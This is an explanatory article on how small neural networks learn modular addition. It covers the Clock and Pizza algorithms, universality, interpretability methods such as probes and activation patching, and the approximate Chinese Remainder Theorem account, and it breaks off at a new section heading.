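# How neural networks solve the same algorithmic task in different ways: learned mechanisms, idealised circuits and the invariants they share

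## Algorithms, circuits and invariants in small networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but not the method the trained network uses to get its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that method from the weights and the network's internal activity. Some of its most exact work concerns small networks that learn tasks with fully known rules, such as adding numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59) or checking whether brackets match. Researchers can write out correct methods for these tasks beforehand and compare them with what the network learned. Networks with the same perfect score often differ internally from one another and from the procedure a person would have designed. But any correct solution has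 to respect certain properties of the task, which limits how much the networks can differ.

### A task and a network that learns it

An algorithmic task is one whose correct output follows from an exact rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, built such tasks from the tables of mathematical operations, for example division modulo 97. They turned each entry of a table into an equation, with a separate symbol for each of the 97 numbers. They trained a network on some of the equations and tested it on the rest, so it had to fill in the missing entries, much as in a Sudoku. The network received no digits and nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so it could learn the properties of a number only from the equations in which that number appears. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for such a network, since renaming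 the symbols turns one table into the other.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. This task has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and 59 possible answers. One of their networks is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models. It represents each number by an embedding, which is a list of values (a vector). Attention then computes how much each position in the input should draw on the others and adds up their vectors in those proportions, which brings the information about a and b together at one position. Next, a ReLU layer forms many weighted sums of the values it receives, replaces every negative sum with zero, and combines the results again. Without that replacement, the layer could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. Finally, the network produces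 59 logits, one score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

Attention and the ReLU layer each add their output to a shared running total, the residual stream. Researchers can therefore split the network's final state into contributions from individual parts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in training equations, measures how far the logits are from favouring the right answers, shifts each weight slightly to reduce this error, and repeats this thousands of times. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different weights and the same accuracy. Networks on these tasks often show grokking, a long delay between fitting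 the training equations and getting the unseen ones right. In one run on division modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw near-perfect accuracy on the training equations within a thousand steps, but on the unseen equations only after close to a million. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks only memorised the training equations, even when these made up 95 per cent of the table.

### Function, algorithm and circuit

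A perfect score shows only which function a network computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, and not which algorithm it uses. Suppose two people want to know whether a drawer holds as many forks as knives. One counts each kind and compares the totals. The other removes a fork and a knife together until one kind runs out, then checks whether any of the other kind is left. Both methods always give the same answer, so they compute the same function, but only counting requires a memory for numbers. The answers alone cannot distinguish the two people, but watching their hands or studying the mistakes they make when tired probably would.

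The same steps can also be carried out by different means. Two people who both count, for example, may do it on their fingers or on paper. In a network, a circuit is the subset of parts that carry out the steps, such as attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) or single neurons, together with the connections that pass information between them. "Mechanism" refers to the steps those parts carry out.

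The line between an algorithm and its implementation is not entirely firm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of a point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may store the points in a linked list and another in a queue. Both programs run breadth-first search, even though their machine code differs considerably. Researchers disagree about how much detail one may ignore before calling two circuits the same algorithm, and they have argued about this most directly in the case of modular addition.

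### Idealised circuits and invariants

An idealised circuit is an exact, noise-free version of a mechanism, which a person writes as formulas or sets directly as weights. An early example comes from *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues worked out how an image-recognition network detects curves and then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The handmade detector behaved much like the learned one, but the learned one also contained many small weights whose role they did not understand. Such unexplained parts may be noise, or they may belong to something the idealisation missed. They are seldom negligible in larger networks. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

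An invariant is a property of the task that every correct solution must respect. If a rises by one and b falls by one, a + b stays the same, so a correct network that answers 14 to 8 + 6 must also answer 14 to 9 + 5 and to 10 + 4. Modulo 59, each answer has exactly 59 input pairs, and a correct network must score that answer highest for all of them, whatever its internal mechanism. The invariant does not fix the size of the winning logit. One network may get 8 + 6 right by a wide margin and 20 + 53 (also 14, modulo 59) by a narrow one, while another has similar margins for both, and this difference gives some evidence about the mechanism each network uses.

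Equivariance is a related property, in which a change to the input produces a matching change in the output. If *a* alone increases by one, the answer also increases by one. Weights can be equivariant too. Olah and colleagues found that in the curve detectors, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve each neuron detects.

### Groups, cosets and the parity of a permutation

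Several of the tasks come from group theory. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. The operation is associative, so (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6, with 0 as the identity and 4 as the inverse of 2.

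Within this group, {0, 3} is a subgroup, a smaller group in its own right, because adding 0s and 3s only ever gives 0 or 3. Shifting it by 1 and by 2 gives {1, 4} and {2, 5}. These three sets are the cosets of {0, 3}. They are equal in size, do not overlap and together cover the whole group. The subgroup {0, 2, 4} has two cosets, itself and {1, 3, 5}. Knowing which coset contains a number narrows down its value. For example, a number in both {1, 4} and {0, 2, 4} must be 4. A network could therefore reach an exact answer by combining several such coarse facts.

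The permutation group S<sub>n</sub> consists of all the ways to rearrange n items. S<sub>5</sub> has 120 members. Multiplying two permutations means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB.

Any permutation can be built from swaps of two items, usually in many ways. Turning ABC into CBA takes a single swap of A and C, or three swaps of neighbours (ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA). It can also take five or seven swaps, but never an even number. This is because swapping two neighbours changes the number of pairs in the wrong order by exactly one, and swapping any two items is equivalent to an odd number of neighbour swaps, so every swap changes whether the number of such pairs is odd or even. A permutation therefore fixes the parity of the number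 of swaps (whether it is odd or even), but not the number itself. The even permutations form a subgroup that contains half of S<sub>n</sub> (for n of two or more), and the odd ones form its other coset.

Parity is an invariant in the task of multiplying permutations, because the parities of two permutations determine the parity of their product. The product of two odd permutations is even, and the product of an odd and an even permutation is odd. A network that returns the right product must also get its parity right, but only examining its internals can show whether it computes parity as an intermediate step.

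### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was a few simple features found in several image-recognition networks. They wrote that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and studying one network would inform the study of the next. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to choose a handful of socially important models, study each from scratch, and hope that the models stopped changing every year.

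Small algorithmic tasks are useful for testing the hypothesis because researchers know the correct answers, and many correct methods, in advance. The results also bear on whether small networks are worth studying. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that lessons from small networks will carry over to the largest models if universality holds, and that otherwise the field should focus on automated methods that work directly on those models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what the systems share, and so should allow a simpler description than any one system does.

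Whether networks count as learning the same solution depends on what has to match. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that all networks with similar training develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality requires only that they share underlying principles, which they may implement in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their experiments with mathematical groups favoured the weak form because the components the networks learned varied with the random seed, although later researchers disputed the mechanism they had inferred. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole field. They find good evidence for recurring computational patterns, but less evidence that internal representations converge, and that evidence relies on fragile measures of similarity.

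*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers a position between the two, based on a toy transformer and a small language model. Features in two networks trained from different seeds match once the coordinates of one network are rotated to line up with the other's. A researcher who compared the raw directions would wrongly conclude that the networks had learned different things.

It is still hard to say how often any version of universality holds, because most circuit studies examine a single model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Position* and propose that researchers describe mechanisms at a level of abstraction that stays the same across seeds. They concede that even high-level mechanisms vary widely in some settings. Choosing a different level therefore doesn't guarantee universality, and a description vague enough to fit every network may contain little useful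 information about any of them.

### Three different claims

The statement that networks solve a task "in different ways" can mean several things, and each requires its own evidence.

Different networks may learn different mechanisms for the same task. Only a comparison of several networks can support this claim. Zhong and colleagues compared networks that learned addition from the same data but had different designs and starting weights. Some used a method the researchers called the Clock, some used one they called the Pizza, and others used something more complicated.

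One network may run several mechanisms at once. In the same experiments, some networks had several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm side by side, and their combined output was more reliable than that of any single copy. A correct description of one copy is therefore an incomplete explanation of the network.

Solving a task "in different ways" may also mean that one network admits several explanations, so that the variety lies in the descriptions. A single set of weights may fit two accounts of what it computes, each of which passes the tests its proponents chose. The problem of identifiability is whether the evidence rules out all but one explanation.

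Two teams may each study one network trained on the same task and report different mechanisms. The networks may differ, both may contain both mechanisms with each team having found only one, or both descriptions may fit both networks equally well. These possibilities are easy to confuse because each could lead to the same published reports. To distinguish them, each team would have to test the other's explanation on its own network.

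### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. For a network that multiplies permutations, one might train a probe on the output of the ReLU layer to tell even products from odd ones. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in readable form, but the network may not use it, since later layers may ignore it. A sufficiently powerful probe may even compute the quantity from other information in the activity, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a comparison with probes trained on random labels. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

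Ablation tests whether a network needs a part by overwriting that part's activity, typically with zeros or its average value, and measuring the effect on performance. A collapse in accuracy suggests that the network needed the part, but it does not show what the part computes, and the artificial values may themselves disturb the rest of the network. Unchanged accuracy does not prove that the part was idle, because other parts can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads in language models, which become active when another head fails. In one case, the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Ablation is more informative when an explanation predicts both which removals will harm performance and which will not. Chughtai and colleagues removed the components that their explanation required, which destroyed performance,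 and then those it classed as noise, which did no harm and often helped.

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another run on a different input. Suppose a researcher copies the activity of some part from the run on 3 + 4 into the run on 10 + 20. If the answer changes from 30 to 7, that part carries enough information to determine the sum. Copying from 3 + 4 into 5 + 2 should then leave the answer at 7, and if the logits still shift, the part carries something besides the sum. Patching is more selective than ablation because it changes only the activity that differs between the two inputs, but this also means it can't reveal the role of activity that is the same for both.

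The direction of copying also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two parts that feed a third. If either one is enough for a correct answer, spoiling only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. If the answer needs both, restoring only one in a spoiled run has no effect. Experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input can also lead to different interpretations.

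Patching results hold only for the inputs tested. This is a severe restriction in a language model, but it nearly disappears for addition modulo 59, where the 3,481 inputs make only about 12 million ordered pairs and a computer can test them all. Even then, patching cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same outcome for every patch. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that requires interventions on a proposed algorithm to match interventions on the network. It rules out some of the rival explanations but does not always leave only one.

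## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of how a trained network performs modular addition. Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It placed the numbers on circles and added their angles, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. Their Pizza algorithm uses the same circles but combines the numbers differently.

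### Numbers on circles

On a clock face, the number t is at an angle of 30° × t from the top. A network that adds modulo p can arrange its p numbers on a circle in a similar way, with t at the angle wt, where w = 360° × k/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to p. At frequency 1 the numbers are in their usual order. At frequency 5 on a twelve-hour clock, 1 is at 150°, 2 at 300° and 3 at 90°, but each number still has its own position and adding one is always a turn of 150°. Frequency 2 would put 1 and 7 in the same position, because 2 and 12 share a factor. When p is prime, as 59 and 113 are, no two numbers share a position. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113 and 29 modulo 59.

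A point on the circle has two coordinates, cos(wt) and sin(wt). Nanda and colleagues trained a network whose embeddings had 128 values per number, enough for many circles at once. They found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Arbitrary vectors would have contained all the frequencies in similar amounts. The trained embeddings contained only six in substantial amounts, and the later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

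Four more runs with different seeds also produced circles, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The task doesn't favour any particular frequency, because multiplying every number by 2 modulo 113 only renames the symbols and addition works as before. Across 100,000 seeds, McCracken and colleagues found each frequency about equally often in networks without attention. Even where networks consistently learn circles, the frequencies they use are therefore an accident of training.

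### The Clock

The Clock has three steps. First, the network looks up the two points (cos(wa), sin(wa)) and (cos(wb), sin(wb)). Second, it combines them into the point at the sum of their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Third, it compares this point with the position of each possible answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products (a dot product). The result is the logit for c:

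Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero modulo p, so the right answer gets the highest score.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 at frequency 1, 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, the position of 2. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 240° + 180° = 420°, or one full turn plus 60°. The logit for 2 is 1, the logits for its neighbours 1 and 3 are 0.87, and the logit for 8, on the opposite side of the circle, is −1.

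With 113 answers on the circle, neighbouring answers are much closer together. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two logits puts it far below the right answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 has high logits at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but its logit at frequency 52 is clearly negative. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. This is why Nanda and colleagues think the network uses several circles.

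The second step requires the network to multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the vectors by weights that depend on the inputs. In each of the four attention heads, the weight on a was close to one half plus a multiple of a difference between two waves, such as cos(wa) − cos(wb), and the weight on b was the remainder. If the vectors contain sin(wa) and sin(wb), multiplying out gives several terms, including sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb), which is sin(w(a + b)). But only two of the heads computed such products, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two passed on enlarged copies of the embeddings. The ReLU layer must have supplied the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so even in this network attention did only part of the multiplying.

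The formula, a sum of five cosines with one for each frequency, reproduced 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Performance fell below chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, but removing everything else from the logits cut the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by 70 per cent. The idealised Clock performed better than the network it came from because it leaves out parts that slightly harmed performance.

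The researchers also followed the mechanism through training to explain grokking. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000, the circular mechanism grew, but accuracy on unseen questions stayed low. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply.

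### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, and its behaviour matched the Clock. In Model A, they fixed the attention weights so the network always added the vectors of the two numbers in the same proportions, which removed the easiest way to multiply. Model A still reached perfect accuracy, and its embeddings still formed circles.

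The Pizza begins with the same two points on the circle as the Clock but then takes their average, which is the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The first factor is a signed length that depends only on the difference between a and b, and the second is a direction that depends only on their sum. The midpoint of two neighbouring numbers lies near the rim, and that of two numbers far apart lies near the centre.

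All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. For the answer 2 modulo 12, the midpoints of (1, 1) and (0, 2) lie at 30°, while those of (7, 7) and (8, 6) lie on the other side of the centre, at 210°. The area around this line consists of two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza, and the twelve answers divide the disc into 24 slices. The network still has to treat the two opposite slices as one answer, and it does so by doubling the angle. Twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60°. After doubling, the dot product with each answer's position gives

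Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock logit multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 60°, so 2 again has the highest logit, but it is 0.87 instead of 1. The logits for 1 and 3 are 0.75.

The answer depends only on a + b in both algorithms, which is an invariant they share. Replacing 8 + 6 with 9 + 5 leaves every Clock logit unchanged, while it shrinks all the Pizza logits by the same proportion and so preserves their order.

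When the factor is zero, every answer gets a logit of zero and the order disappears. This happens for 1 and 7, which stand at 30° and 210°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pair (2, 8) has the same midpoint but sums to 10 instead of 8, so no later step could use the midpoint alone to distinguish the two pairs. The Clock still gets the right answer for 1 and 7 because it adds the angles, and 30° + 210° = 240° is the position of 8. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only about 0.03 for the worst pairs, so a little noise is enough to make the answer wrong.

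### Doubling an angle with ReLUs

The Pizza requires absolute values instead of the products the Clock requires, and a ReLU layer produces absolute values easily. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly the first coordinate of the point at the doubled angle. Doing the same after rotating the axes by 45° gives the second coordinate.

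The two curves agree exactly at 0°, 45° and 90° but differ in between. At t = 22.5°, for example, |cos t| − |sin t| is 0.54, while cos 2t is 0.71. Most of this error affects the length of the result, not its direction. For 8 + 6, the approximation points to about 63° instead of 60°, which is still much closer to 2 than to any other answer. Modulo 59, neighbouring answers are only 6.1° apart, so an error of more than about 3° on a single circle would put the result closer to a wrong answer.

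Trained networks use more terms than this minimal circuit. Zhong and colleagues analysed a related network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and passes them through two ReLU layers. Removing the second layer left accuracy at 100 per cent. The first-layer neurons split into groups, one for each circle. The largest circle had 44 neurons, each taking its own weighted sum of x and y, and their combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle. Later researchers explained such a sum over many neurons as a form of numerical integration.

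The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| does not depend on these details. The researchers proved that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that stays the same when a and b are swapped contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). They therefore defined the Pizza by this pattern in the logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons. This definition makes the Pizza easy to recognise from a network's outputs, but quite different circuits could meet it.

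### Telling the two apart

Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so a small change to the embedding of a has the same effect as an equal change to that of b. In the Clock, the embeddings are multiplied together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The researchers computed these responses (gradients) for a random sample of inputs and answers and measured how well their directions agreed. Agreement was 99.37 per cent for Model A and 33.36 per cent for Model B. Model A's high score is unsurprising, because its fixed attention weights leave it few ways of treating the two numbers differently. The measure is more informative in networks that could have treated them either alike or differently.

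The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the spread of these logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means that the difference hardly affects it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

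Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza and symmetric gradients as a reason to rule out the Clock. High distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for the Clock. Some of their networks had no attention and received the two embeddings concatenated rather than added. These networks scored very high on distance irrelevance, but their logits did not quite match the Clock's pattern.

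For a closer comparison, the researchers tested one circle at a time. They first computed the principal components of the embeddings, which are the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most, in descending order. In Model A, the first three pairs of components formed circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The researchers then ran the network with only one circle left in the embeddings and compared all of its logits with both formulas. For each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

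The Clock and Pizza formulas overlap so much that each fits the other's logits well, so a figure of 75 per cent is not good evidence for the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial logits made from the Pizza formula, and that the reverse fit also gives 81 per cent. A better test is to fit the Clock formula first and measure how much more variance the Pizza terms explain. For artificial Pizza logits, they explained another 19 percentage points. In that paper's own networks, which add modulo 31, the gain was at most 0.12 points, about what noise would give. Nanda and colleagues reported 95 per cent for the Clock formula, which is also well above 81, so a pure Pizza algorithm could not have produced their logits.

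However, logits alone are not enough to determine what happens inside a network. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined Models A and B in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded that both run the same algorithm.

### Several imperfect copies

With a single circle, Model A answered only 32.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. More circles help because two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle usually aren't on the others. For example, in 0 + 26 modulo 59, the two numbers are almost exactly opposite on the circle with frequency 17, where the Pizza's factor is 0.03. On the circles with frequencies 3 and 44 the factor is 0.53 and 0.34, so the model can get the answer from those two.

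Model B reached 100 per cent accuracy with three circles. As the Clock formula predicts, its accuracy on a single circle did not depend on the difference between a and b. However, its logits varied with the sum, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but reads off the answer imperfectly when it has only one circle.

Model A had a second way to handle opposite pairs. Each of its three main circles had a partner with twice the frequency, which the researchers call an accompanying Pizza. Doubling the frequency moves opposite numbers to the same point. At frequency 2 on the twelve-hour clock, 1, 7 and their midpoint are all at 60°. The accompanying Pizza gives the highest score to the answer whose ordinary clock position is directly opposite the midpoint. Here that is 240°, the position of 8, which is the right answer.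 In general, its logit is −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the value for the main circle. This logit most strongly favours the right answer where the main Pizza fails, but it is misleading where the main Pizza does well. The table shows this for four pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 12. The last column adds the accompanying logit at half strength, a proportion chosen for illustration.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza | Accompanying Pizza | Pizza + half accompanying |
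|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the combined column, the right answer has a positive score for every pair, so the blind spot is gone.

How much Model A relied on the accompanying circles depends on the test. Zhong and colleagues write that these circles play no significant role, because removing them while leaving the rest of the embeddings in place only lowers accuracy from 100 to 99.7 per cent, or by about ten questions. But the three main circles alone reach only 91.4 per cent, and adding the accompanying circles raises this to 100 per cent, a gain of about 300 questions. The weaker directions in the embeddings must be able to do much of the same job as the accompanying circles, just as backup heads in language models can hide the effect of an ablation.

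The researchers suspect that the accompanying circles matter most early in training, before weight decay prunes them. In one network with fixed attention, removing such a circle after 600 of 20,000 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. This result fits their account but comes from a single run.

### Attention rate and width

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with architectures between Model A and Model B. They controlled the architecture with an attention rate. At a rate of 0 the attention weights are constant, at 1 they are the ones the network computes, and at 0.5 they are the average of the two. The researchers drew the rate at random for each network, and in a second set of runs they also varied the width (the number of values in each embedding) from 32 to 512. They kept only runs that answered all the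 held-out questions correctly.

Among networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly gave Pizzas and high rates mostly gave Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate. The researchers think this is because width helps some parts of the network more than others. An attention weight remains a single number however wide the network is, while the ordinary layers gain many more values. If this is right, a wide enough network should sometimes learn a Pizza even with full attention. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a full-attention network with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, even lower than Model A's.

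A network with ordinary attention can therefore use the Clock, but does not have to. A network may also switch from one algorithm to the other during training. In one network with full attention, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early and then gradually disappeared.

Both algorithms and the transition between them persisted with little change when the researchers replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, gave the first and second number separate embeddings, and added an equals sign to the input, as Nanda and colleagues had done. How the network first combines the two numbers mattered far more, as the networks that received them side by side had shown.

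### Networks without clear circles

This account applies to a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Among the transformers they trained successfully, 34.31 per cent of those with one layer had circular embeddings by their criterion, compared with 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves when plotted along their principal components. The researchers excluded these networks from the main comparison and left them for future study.

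These figures seem to conflict with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which cites seven earlier papers for the view that circular structure is a robust regularity in modular addition. Part of the difference comes from the criterion used. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely each of the first four principal components follows a single wave, and counted a network as circular only if the average was at least 99.5 per cent, so a network with recognisable circles can still fail the test.

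McCracken and colleagues suggest that the looping curves come from plotting one coordinate of one circle against one coordinate of another, in which case the network may be using ordinary circles. In a network that adds modulo 91, they plotted pairs of principal components and checked the frequency of each component. Pairs with the same frequency formed a circle, while pairs with different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, formed a looping figure called a Lissajous curve.

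This cannot fully resolve the open problems about non-circular embeddings, although they present it as doing so. The criterion of Zhong and colleagues applies to each component separately, so a network with one pure wave at frequency 35 and another at frequency 8 would pass it. The networks that failed must have had components that were not pure waves. Some of these components may still come from circles, because principal component analysis can blend two circles of nearly equal size. Others may really contain mixtures. In about a quarter of their own runs, McCracken and colleagues found neurons that combine several multiples of one frequency.

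Non-circular arrangements also appear where blending cannot explain them. *Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) describes a small network trained with only two embedding values per number, which leaves room for just one circle. Some of its embeddings formed circles and others formed grids.

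## Modular addition: whether the Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Seven months later Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, made the stronger claim that the trained networks do not differ in the way Zhong and colleagues had described. Their reason was that even a network with ordinary attention begins by adding the two embeddings, as the Pizza does. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because two circuits could follow the same template and still carry out its steps differently.

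### Adding with remainders

The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. A number's remainders on division by 7 and by 13 then determine it modulo 91. We can therefore add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7, they leave 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, and 23 leaves 10. The numbers that leave 3 modulo 7 form the coset {3, 10, 17, 24, …}, and those that leave 10 modulo 13 form the coset {10, 23, 36, …}. The only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets is 10, which matches 50 + 51 = 101 modulo 91.

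Waves can do the same job. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value everywhere on a coset of the first kind, and a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers. If the right answer is 10, adding one wave of each frequency, both with a peak at 10, gives it a score of 2. The runner-up is 24, which has the right remainder modulo 7 but is off by one modulo 13. It scores 1.89, only 0.11 less than the right answer.

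McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn this method whenever the modulus had suitable factors. The networks often learned one frequency that matched an exact coset, but they also learned others that did not, and the neurons behaved much the same in both cases. Networks also learn addition just as well with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no useful cosets. The researchers therefore looked for a looser version of the theorem.

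### One wave per neuron

Their account starts from a model of a single neuron in the first ReLU layer. A "simple neuron" has one frequency and two preferred inputs, s and t. Its preactivation, the weighted sum it computes before the ReLU, is

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

and its weight to the logit for answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)). The neuron responds most strongly when a = s and b = t, and then it raises the logit for their sum the most.

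A neuron modulo 59 with frequency 17, s = 8 and t = 6 peaks at 8 + 6 and favours the answer 14. It responds almost as strongly to 15 + 6, because adding 7 to a number at this frequency moves it through two full turns and 6.1° more (17 × 7 = 119, and 119 = 2 × 59 + 1). The wave becomes a single smooth wave of frequency 1 when its values are read in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. McCracken and colleagues call this reordering remapping. The step size differs by frequency, so frequency 3 uses steps of 20 and frequency 15 uses steps of 4. Neurons from Model A, Model B and a network without attention looked quite different before remapping and nearly identical after it.

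This model differs from the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which neurons in the ReLU layer already contain products of waves in a and b. To test the model, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, over a grid of learning rates and weight-decay settings with ten seeds each. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over much of the grid. Sums of separate waves in a and b were enough in every layer of networks without attention, but only in the first layer of transformers, whose later layers also needed waves in a + b.

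*Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, also found such a neuron in a two-layer transformer. The neuron almost exactly matched a theoretical wave of frequency 11.

### Approximate cosets

An approximate coset is a run of consecutive numbers in the remapped order. At frequency 11 modulo 66, the wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so 0, 6 and 12 all get the value 1 and belong to an ordinary coset. Modulo 67, the same frequency gives them the values 1, 0.996 and 0.98, so they are no longer equivalent, but a neuron responds to them in nearly the same way.

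Model A's main frequencies were 17, 3 and 44, and 44 is the mirror image of 15. The table shows the approximate cosets around 14, the answer to 8 + 6, with three steps on each side.

| Frequency | Step | Approximate coset around 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 52, 0, 7, **14**, 21, 28, 35 |
| 3 | 20 | 13, 33, 53, **14**, 34, 54, 15 |
| 44 | 4 | 2, 6, 10, **14**, 18, 22, 26 |

Only 14 appears in all three rows. A trained network adds scores instead of intersecting sets, and its cosines fall gradually rather than cutting off after three steps. If each frequency contributes a cosine of equal weight, 14 scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 34 and 53, each score 1.94.

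The abstract algorithm uses a small number of frequencies, each with neurons that peak in different places, and adds up the neurons' contributions, so that the approximate cosets overlap most at a + b. The neurons of one frequency form a cluster, and each cluster is roughly equivariant. In one network, raising both a and b by 2 shifted the clusters' contributions to the logits by about 4, though the shift was less accurate for a cluster of only four neurons than for the larger ones.

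### How many frequencies a network needs

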